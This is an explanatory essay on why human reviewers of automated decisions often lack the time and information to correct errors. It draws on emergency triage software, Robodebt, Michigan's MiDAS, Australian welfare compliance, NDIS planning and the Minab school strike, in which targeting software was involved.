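# Human review of automated decisions: too little time to correct errors, and professional judgement left out

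## How automation takes time and interpretation away from people

An automated decision system is software that turns collected data into a decision, or into a recommendation for a person to approve. Hospitals use such systems to rank patients, banks to grant credit, employers to sort applicants and welfare agencies to decide who qualifies for a benefit. Some use machine learning to derive their rules from past cases, while others follow rules a programmer wrote. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, covers both kinds.

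Organisations usually also appoint a reviewer who can approve, change or stop the system's decisions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Professional judgement here means a trained person's interpretation of a particular case, including facts and context missing from the data. To exercise it, a reviewer needs time and some familiarity with the case, and automation tends to reduce both.

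### Why organisations automate

There are good reasons to automate decisions, as emergency departments clearly show. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports that nurses have three to five minutes to combine a patient's complaint, vital signs and history during triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes triage software that displays its recommendation within seconds of receiving the data.

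Consistency is another reason for automating. Two nurses may rank the same patient differently, while software with fixed rules gives the same answer to the same inputs at any hour. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) lists this variability among the weaknesses of traditional triage, along with limited predictive accuracy. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) notes that nurses work from the little information available at first contact, and that machine learning may improve the early ranking of risk. In many fields, statistical rules have matched or beaten trained people at prediction, though how far that settles who should decide is still disputed.

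Hospitals also have a financial incentive to use the software. Levin and colleagues compared three American emergency departments before and after it was introduced. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the departments handled about 7,800 more visits in 180 days without adding staff or space. Revenue rose by $15.4 million. Operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most hospital costs are treated as fixed, but by only $0.9 million if every extra visit costs as much as an average one. These figures would be hard for a hospital manager to ignore, even though some of the researchers work for Danaher, a diagnostics company, and the rollout ran from 2021 to 2023, when the pandemic was also affecting patient numbers.

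Even without automation, overcrowding can leave triage nurses too little time to assess patients and interpret what they see. For *Assessments Under Pressure*, Gorick, McGee and Smith (2025) interviewed eleven British triage nurses, who described crowded corridors, shortened assessments and shifts without breaks. Several worried that they were missing cues.

### One patient, five steps

In an invented example, a 64-year-old man comes into a hospital on a winter evening and says at the desk that he feels dizzy. His daughter is holding him up by the arm.

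Data collection comes first. An experienced nurse would notice the man's walk, posture, colour and breathing within seconds. *The Value of the First Clinical Impression as Assessed by 18 Observations* (Tschoellitsch, Krummenacker and colleagues, 2023) used a list drawn up by doctors and nurses at an Austrian hospital, ranging from posture and facial expression to slippers, the smell of alcohol and a packed suitcase. The invented hospital's software takes only the inputs used by the real tool in the study by Levin and colleagues: age, sex, mode of arrival, five vital signs, the main complaint and the list of active medical problems. It therefore records "walked in" both for this man and for someone who walked in easily with a sprained finger. The daughter's arm could be recorded too, but whoever specified the software chose a shorter list. In the study by Tschoellitsch and colleagues, a medical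 student entered all 18 observations on a handheld device, and after age, the ability to walk was the most useful of them for predicting urgency.

The readings then go into the stored record. The man's systolic blood pressure is 118, which looks normal, but a nurse who asked whether that was usual for him might learn that he normally runs at 160, making 118 a steep drop. The experienced nurses Gorick and colleagues interviewed interpreted vital signs this way, by comparing them with the patient's usual state, while less experienced nurses often recorded the numbers at face value. The record contains the 118 reading and a problem list that a clinic last updated two years ago, which the software treats as current.

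The software computes a score from these inputs. The tool in the American hospitals estimates three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that he will need an emergency operation, and that the hospital will admit him. Suppose the dizzy man's figures are 2, 1 and 25 per cent. A nurse might instead have considered what could happen to him during two hours in a packed waiting room, and she might have felt uneasy before she could say why. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills* quotes a nurse as saying, "It's not just the numbers." The nurses in the British interviews treated such unease as a reason to check further, and admitted that appearances can mislead.

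Somebody has to set cut-offs to turn a probability into a decision. In the real tool, a high enough chance of intensive care, death or emergency surgery produces level 1 or 2, the most urgent, and the chance of admission sorts everyone else into levels 3 to 5. The dizzy man gets a 3. The nurse sees the level on her screen with a short explanation, and she can override it. Nurses could do the same in the nine Shanghai hospitals that Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*. But where the nurse used to assess the patient and then choose a level, she now starts with a level and must find grounds for rejecting it.

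The most urgent patients go straight in and the mildest often go to a fast-track area, while those in the middle typically wait longer. As soon as she clicks, the invented hospital's software puts the man eleventh in the queue, and it re-sorts the queue whenever somebody new arrives, without anyone's approval. A nurse managing the queue by watching the patients could have moved him up when his face turned grey, but the software can move him up only on new data, which it won't have until someone measures his blood pressure again.

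### Losing time and losing the patient

People can run out of time to correct automated decisions in two ways. A system may act on a single case before anyone can stop it, or cases may pile up faster than people can review them, even if each one alone leaves enough time. Either way, people can prevent lasting damage only if their response time is shorter than the time to harm. The time to harm runs from the system's error to irreversible damage. The response time is how long people need to notice the error, understand it, decide what to do and make the correction take effect. A letter that wrongly ends a benefit may leave weeks for correction, while an error by an automatic emergency brake may leave only a fraction of a second.

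Organisations typically install these systems to speed up decisions, as EDPS observes, but reviewers still need time to respond. This gap is widening with AI agents, programs that carry out long chains of steps on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who face more actions and outputs than they can meaningfully review and end up approving one request after another without paying close attention.

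The loss of interpretation is harder to spot because the paperwork looks complete. The reviewer now sees a score of 3 instead of the man being assessed. That score depends on choices about which data to use, which outcomes to predict and where to set the cut-offs, and the reviewer made none of them. An on-screen explanation is of limited help because it explains the score only in terms of the system's inputs, which don't include the daughter's arm. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes judgements that a person forms alongside a machine from those formed through it, and points out that a reviewer's value as an independent check often depends on this difference.

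The loss of time and the loss of interpretation make each other worse. A nurse with many patients waiting will rely on the score, since reading it takes a second and examining a patient takes minutes. A reviewer who has only the score must reconstruct the case before she can dispute it, so a check the nurse could make at a glance becomes an investigation for the reviewer. Budgets can add to the problem. The American departments handled 9.6 per cent more visits with the same staffing, which helped people who would otherwise have waited, but it suggests that the time saved went into seeing more patients rather than examining each one for longer.

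### Three places for the reviewer

How much a reviewer can do about any of this depends on her place in the process. Baum and Laux replace the field's usual image of a "loop" with a causal test: what happens if the person does nothing? Someone who approves each decision is a gate, because nothing takes effect without her. Someone who supervises is a switch, because the system runs by default and she can stop or change it. Someone who reviews afterwards can alter only later decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical weakness of each position.

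| Place | If the reviewer does nothing | In the invented hospital | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision ("in the loop") | The decision does not take effect | The triage nurse confirms the level | Approval turns into rubber-stamping when cases come fast |
| Supervising with power to stop ("on the loop") | The decision takes effect | The nurse in charge watches the queue and can reorder it | Vigilance fades |
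| Reviewing afterwards ("after the loop") | The decision has already taken effect | A committee studies last month's rankings | Individual harm comes to light late |

The time that passes before a review does not determine its category. If a hospital holds its results overnight and a doctor checks them before release, Baum and Laux would not count her work as after-the-fact review, because she can still change those same results. They also distinguish a short veto window from a required approval, even if the buttons look alike, because a decision goes through if nobody vetoes it but is blocked if a required approval is not given.

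A person can be in the loop for one decision and not for another, so a claim of human control can be both true and misleading. Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a discussion card for British military AI projects, gives the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot decides to launch, and the missile then finds and intercepts its target by itself. Similarly, the invented hospital could truthfully tell an inspector that a nurse approves every urgency level, and the inspector might never learn that nobody approves the order of the queue.

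Requiring human approval at every step does not solve the problem. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, concedes in its guide to human oversight that intervening in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable.

### Automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, against other available evidence. The triage nurse shows it when she notices the man's grey face and accepts the 3 anyway. So does the nurse in charge who sees him slump in his chair and assumes that all is well because no alert has sounded. Accepting a good recommendation is not automation bias, nor is accepting a bad one when no other evidence was available. Experiments have found the bias in experienced professionals as well as beginners. The EDPS argues that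 when a reviewer accepts outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the decision is in effect automated, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement.

The out-of-the-loop problem concerns knowledge more than trust. A person who only monitors loses track of the situation, and then reacts late or wrongly when the machine fails and she has to take over. A sceptic can suffer from it too. The nurse in charge may distrust the software completely and still have no idea which of forty people in the waiting room has got worse in the past hour. (The name invites confusion, since people also call a system "out of the loop" when it runs with no human involvement at all.)

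### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how good automation produces bad supervisors. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and flight decks. In her account, designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much as possible. Operators are left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including the hardest ones. In practice, they must watch the machine and take over when it fails.

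Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill decays without use. People learn how a process behaves only by acting and seeing the results, and that knowledge also fades when they rarely use it. Yet a takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so the operator then needs more skill than average and a lighter workload. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

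To take over, operators also need to know what the process is currently doing, which takes time to learn. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Somebody who has to step in at once must act on very little information. Monitoring is also hard, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

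Bainbridge argued that an operator who must check a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". If the computer decides faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear on what basis the operator can judge them.

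The argument applies only partly to a hospital, because it assumes that the monitor and the machine work from the same information. The triage nurse can see the man's arm and grey face, so she can catch a wrong level 3 without having to out-compute the software. She also stays in practice if she still assesses patients herself before she looks at the level. The argument applies most strongly to a reviewer who sits elsewhere with the same data as the software and less time to read it. Mitchell and colleagues think it also applies to people who supervise AI agents, and cite early evidence that programmers grow distant from the code they are supposed to review.

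Among other remedies, Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible, but did not conclude that plants should return to manual control. The systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

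## Checking what the data leave out

The first step in setting up human review is to find out where errors enter the data and what the record cannot show. Otherwise, even a careful reviewer who works from the same record as the software will repeat its mistakes.

Errors arise in four main ways, and all four could affect the dizzy man in the invented hospital. His problem list is two years out of date. The software might match databases wrongly and attach the file of another man with the same name and date of birth. It ranks the less urgent patients by their chance of admission, which is a proxy (a recorded quantity used in place of what matters) for how soon they need a doctor. The form also has no field for recording that his daughter is holding him up.

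Someone who compares the record with its source can catch an old entry or a wrong match, because the record is false. The same comparison won't expose a bad proxy or a missing field, since every entry on the form may be accurate. (An old record also figures in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the subject of the next section.)

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, combined several of these faults. It began with pilots in 2015, and a Royal Commission, a public inquiry, reported on it in 2023. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared while on benefit. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly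 over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and calculated a debt. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone.

But the law based benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. She claims benefit for those 13 and truthfully declares no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, even when she had no work. To work out the size of the debt, suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200.

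| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$100 |
| False debt | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,200, and the scheme's 10 per cent penalty would bring it to A$5,720, although she owes nothing. The errors do not cancel out over the year. Averaging halves her income in the fortnights she worked, but she claimed no benefit then, so there is no payment to correct in her favour.

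Averaging gives the right answer only when income is steady. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the Royal Commission, explained that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have a steady income, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, adds that government departments already held data contradicting the assumption of steady income.

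Replying to the department's letter did not always help. Some people confirmed the yearly figure online because it was correct, but were not warned that the software would then average it. Others never saw the letter because the department had sent it to an address that was years out of date, and when they did not reply, the software averaged their income anyway. The software also failed to match some employers' names across the databases, so it counted the same earnings twice.

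Before Robodebt, staff treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give more specific payment details. Officers sometimes averaged income too, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the person had agreed that the result matched their actual earnings. Averaging did far less damage when someone first checked whether it suited the case.

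After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process. Carney, citing the commission, puts the total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. In 2020 the government promised refunds, which came to A$746 million for about 381,000 people. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

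One bad assumption could do this much harm because software applies a rule to every case that fits it. A method that is wrong in 1 per cent of cases will produce 200 errors a year in an office that handles 20,000 cases a year, and 10,400 in one that handles 20,000 a week. Automation also removes the disagreements between officers that can expose a mistake, because a program gives the same wrong answer every time.

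Correcting individual cases did little to stop the scheme. Members of the appeals tribunal set aside some debts, ruling that averaging alone could not prove them. The department obtained other evidence in those cases, as the tribunal directed, but kept averaging everyone else's income.

### When a proxy fails

Robodebt's average was a proxy for fortnightly income, and people who still had their payslips could show that it was wrong. Errors in many other proxies are harder to detect because nobody has the true figure. The best-known example is software used in American health care to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The software predicted each patient's medical costs, and hospitals used the prediction as a measure of medical need.

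The software predicted patients' costs, which depend on how much care people receive as well as on how ill they are. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. At the score that qualified patients for automatic selection, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. An ordinary accuracy test would probably not have revealed the problem, because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

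Doctors could also choose patients for the programme, but their choices undid only a small part of the bias. Changing what the software predicted worked much better. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, and it reduced their measure of bias by 84 per cent. Asking doctors to review the software's decisions may therefore help much less than choosing a better target for it to predict. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, about the findings.

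*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a model at the centre of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, the tax authority used it to score benefit applications for the risk of fraud, and it gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality. Nationality doesn't show whether a parent has paid the childcare provider. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand but received no explanation of the scores, so they knew an application had been flagged but not what to look for.

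The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and some had to repay large sums over minor paperwork errors. The Dutch government resigned over this in January 2021. The model was only one of the causes. Officials and courts had read the law as requiring full repayment even after small mistakes, and investigators had stopped payments to whole groups of parents without examining each family's case.

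### Facts with no field on the form

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency needed to know why a claimant's figures were wrong, which is hard to record on a form. Fraud requires intent, but an honest person may misunderstand a question about earnings. Government Technology reported that the agency's software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015. It decided cases going back as far as 2007. The plaintiffs in the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* alleged that MiDAS sent multiple-choice questionnaires to online accounts that many of them no longer used, and that it recorded fraud if nobody answered within ten days.

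MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the state re-examined some of them and found that the system had been wrong 93 per cent of the time. The Associated Press (2017) explained that this rate applies to the cases the computer decided, which included about 20,000 falsely accused people. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part, and Government Technology described the error rate there as lower but still significant. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that some staff involvement was enough.

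The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's own figures suggest that its errors usually lay in the accusation of fraud rather than in the calculation of overpayments. Its report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes only 5 per cent of its reversals to the absence of any overpayment. Claimants could appeal, but the process was slow. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) describes a backlog of appeals that began to grow before MiDAS started and peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

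A conversation can bring out facts that a form has missed. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework requires jobseekers to complete tasks such as attending appointments, and penalises those who repeatedly fail. Private employment firms record most of the failures, but officials at Services Australia, the benefits agency, talk to people before imposing a financial penalty. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the officials investigated 18,170 recorded failures by people at the penalty stage and overturned 27 per cent of them after such a conversation. Illness accounted for 21 per cent of the reversals, and confusion about the requirement, such as turning up at the wrong time or place, accounted for another 21 per cent.

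The officials also assessed whether people could manage their tasks. Of 3,820 people assessed between July and September 2024, 51 per cent could not, and in about 60 per cent of those cases the main reason was something the person had not disclosed before. These people were already in trouble with the system, so the rates don't apply to all jobseekers. Someone facing a penalty also has a motive to offer an excuse, and officials accepted some medical explanations without evidence. But the firms' notes were so thin and generic that an official relying on them alone often could not have told an excuse from a good reason.

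### How discretion moves to the system's designers

An official who hears a good reason can act on it only if she has discretion, the authority to choose according to the circumstances of the case. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers shift that authority away from the officials who handle cases. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet citizens and decide their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle each case, but they enter it into a computer and largely follow the steps on the screen. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles cases almost from beginning to end, and the remaining staff mostly build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public. The paper's examples of system-level bureaucracies are Dutch student grants and traffic fines.

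On this account, the discretion passes to the lawyers, policy staff and programmers who turn a statute into software. They decide what counts as income, which period to use and what happens when an answer is missing. They settle these questions once for everybody, usually without meeting anyone affected. Bovens and Zouridis saw advantages in treating similar cases alike and leaving officials less room for favouritism. They also worried that software would be too rigid for unusual cases and that its designers' choices would escape the scrutiny that officials and legislators face.

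Sometimes nobody exercises the discretion, as a recent Australian case shows. Until April 2022, officials had to cut or cancel the payments of jobseekers at the penalty stage who again failed to meet a requirement without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" so that officials could consider whether the penalty suited the circumstances, for instance when a person had missed a morning appointment but attended later the same day. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the software had not changed and still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a third failure without a reasonable excuse.

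These unlawful cancellations continued until July 2024 and affected 964 people, each of whom faced four weeks without income support. Forty-six per cent of them were First Nations people, who made up only 16 per cent of those using the employment service. Policy staff at the employment department (DEWR) thought its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. An official handled each case, so a diagram of the process would have shown a human decision. But the official decided only whether the excuse was reasonable, and nobody decided whether to cancel. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* reports that the department kept reductions and cancellations on hold until it could demonstrate that the process complied with the law.

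A dispute about Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, involves the same distinction. Guardian Australia (2025) reported, based on an internal staff briefing, that a computer program would generate support plans from mid-2026 and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. In *The NDIS is introducing computer-generated plans. Here's what that means* (2025), a spokesperson for the agency replied that trained assessors would decide what people needed and trained staff would always approve the plans. Both accounts can be true, because an official may interview someone and approve the plan without being able to change the budget that the program calculates from the answers.

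The scheme was using algorithms long before this. iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"* describes an earlier method in which software proposed a typical support package based on a person's age, disability and level of function. Staff could then modify the package if it didn't meet that person's needs. The reported change would remove that power. People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on 'Computer-Generated NDIS Plans'* raised the further concern that participants had no clear guarantee that the process would consider their written evidence.

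The government introduced a new NDIS Bill in May 2026. The Human Technology Institute (2026) objected that it enabled automated decisions while weakening protections for human discretion and oversight. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that Parliament passed the Bill in August amid denials about automation. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub* (2026) still listed the planning rules for consultation that year, so it is too early to judge how much staff will be able to change in practice.

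### Officials' discretion has faults too

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that officials' discretion was often inconsistent and sometimes biased. The NDIA, which runs the disability scheme, gives fairer and more consistent budgets as a reason for its new planning method. Studies of other officials give this argument some support. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) found in *Refugee Roulette* that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88 per cent. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

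The Australian compliance system had similar problems. The employment department checked interviews by the private firms in early 2024 and found that in 54 per cent of them, the firms had not followed the correct procedure for updating the tasks of people who couldn't manage them. In the cases the Ombudsman examined at Services Australia, the outcome depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves and how willing they were to share personal details with a stranger. A conversation therefore helps articulate people more than those who struggle with the language or are ashamed of their circumstances. The Ombudsman also warned that officials with incomplete files may fill the gaps with assumptions and biases.

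This is a good argument against letting each official decide by instinct, but a much weaker one for removing officials from the case. A lot of what compliance officers did before Robodebt was ordinary fact-finding, such as asking when somebody had worked and what the employer had paid. An agency can leave the arithmetic to software, and even fix by rule how much each fact should count, while still having a person establish the facts. Consistency alone also has little value, since Robodebt consistently applied the same faulty method to people with very different working lives.

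### Questions to ask of a data source

Anyone who plans to rely on a data source should put these questions to the people who collect it and to those who use it:

- Who recorded the information, when, and for what purpose? Employers' yearly totals were adequate for the tax office but not for a benefit that depends on fortnightly income.
- When does an entry stop being valid, and who checks before changing it? Deleting records automatically can be as harmful as keeping them too long. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that markers showing a person's vulnerability should never expire automatically, and that staff should contact the person before removing one.
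- What shows that two records belong to the same person or employer, and what does the software do with a doubtful match?
- What does each figure stand in for, and for whom is it most misleading? Obermeyer and colleagues could answer this only because they had separate data on patients' illnesses.
- What would an experienced caseworker ask that the form leaves out? The commission recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff while agencies are still designing a programme.
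- What happens when a field is blank or a letter goes unanswered? Silence may mean only that somebody has moved house.
- Has the law or policy changed since programmers wrote the rule?
- When one correction reveals a general fault, who finds everyone else it has affected?

Before the system goes live, staff should check people's answers against real cases by drawing a random sample of records, tracing each one to its source and speaking to the people concerned. Serious harm is still possible even if the sample contains no errors. If staff check 300 records and find none, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At Robodebt's pace, that would mean 200 wrong letters a week.

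## The Minab school strike: an old record and minutes to check it

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. An American targeting database still listed the building as military, and US forces were attacking so many places that day that staff had little time to recheck each one.

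Most of the dead were children, though the counts differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 victims, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. It puts the total between 157 and 168, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 156. Iranian state media had earlier claimed at least 175, as the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reported in March.

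The evidence indicates that the United States was responsible for the strike, though it has not formally accepted responsibility and President Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us." Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial internal inquiry by the US military also found American forces likely responsible.

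### A school on a list of military targets

The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, which Iran's Revolutionary Guard runs. Satellite images examined by the Post show a wall between the two from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. Anyone with an internet connection could have learned that the building was now a school, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows.

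The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which gathers intelligence for the US military, keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. The Minab entry was probably the responsibility of either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war, but the Post's source could not say which.

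In 2019 an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the targeting database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. An unnamed US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that too few other intelligence and military staffs found out.

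The analyst's correction went somewhere the people choosing targets never looked. When the DIA passed information on the building to Central Command, the building was still coded as a military target, according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry. Their account appeared in a New York Times story that the Oman Observer ran as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

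### More than a thousand targets in a day

American planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen, suggests and ranks targets, and helps choose the weapons. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff planning a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said some processes now take seconds.

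The language models also raised the number of targets Maven can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson (GZERO Media, 2026). O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking a target, because many people work in parallel and most checks on fixed sites happen beforehand. Nobody has published how long anyone spent on the Minab entry. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek only that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets.

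Former officers told Semafor, which published Albergotti's article, that a base like the one in Minab would normally go through several checks. Staff choose such sites long in advance, and military lawyers examine the list. Reviewers look again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can have image-recognition software compare old and new satellite pictures. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison for Minab or ordered "target vetting", an optional check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

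Reports suggest a backlog in checking targets. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and three people familiar with vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said analysts had been unable to update all the information before the strikes began.

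### Fewer people to look for civilians

The Pentagon also had fewer staff whose job was to protect civilians. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the eleven objectives in a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. That month two senior officials separately proposed major changes to the plan. The Secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already ended funding for a civilian-harm data platform and lost or reassigned many of these staff. An official at one regional command said the command had largely given up those staff and duties by March 2025.

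The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which began with a staff of 30, was one of the offices affected by the cuts, according to Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*. It had been updating the "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped this work and that people in the Pentagon knew the list was out of date.

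An accurate no-strike list could have protected the school even if the targeting database was wrong. It is unclear whether the cuts caused the strike. A former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, called the bombing a natural result of the cuts, but the inspector general did not investigate Minab. The list was already out of date before the cuts, and the office might not have reached the school's entry in time even at full strength.

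### People, software or both

Semafor's sources blamed human analysts, who they said had missed changes in the satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it. They said that Central Command had built its list of fixed Iranian targets over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that software would have been less likely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. A former senior defence official was also cautious about blaming Maven and told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list.

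Six months later, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation gave Bloomberg a broader explanation. Chennamkulath (2026) summarises it in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

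The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Analysts could have left an old entry in the database, and Maven could then have used it to recommend the site so precisely that the entry looked current. Bloomberg's sources deserve somewhat more weight because they knew the investigation's findings, which did not exist when Semafor's sources spoke. But they too were anonymous, and "reliance on AI" can mean several things. A reviewer may have seen evidence of a school and approved the strike anyway, which would be automation bias. But if everything on the screen described a naval base, the fault lay with whoever decided that the reviewer needed no other information.

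Palantir says militaries decide how to use its software, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. That would leave the Pentagon responsible for the accuracy of the records. This is reasonable for a database supplier, but less so for a company whose product turns those records into ranked recommendations, because its designers can choose whether users see how old the information is.

Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Cooper has said that humans always do. They may well be right, but the person who approved the strike may have believed that the building was part of a naval base. The public still does not know who approved it.

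Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies what the military already does. He is less interested in dividing the blame between people and machines than in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, which he thinks matters most. Without that check, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

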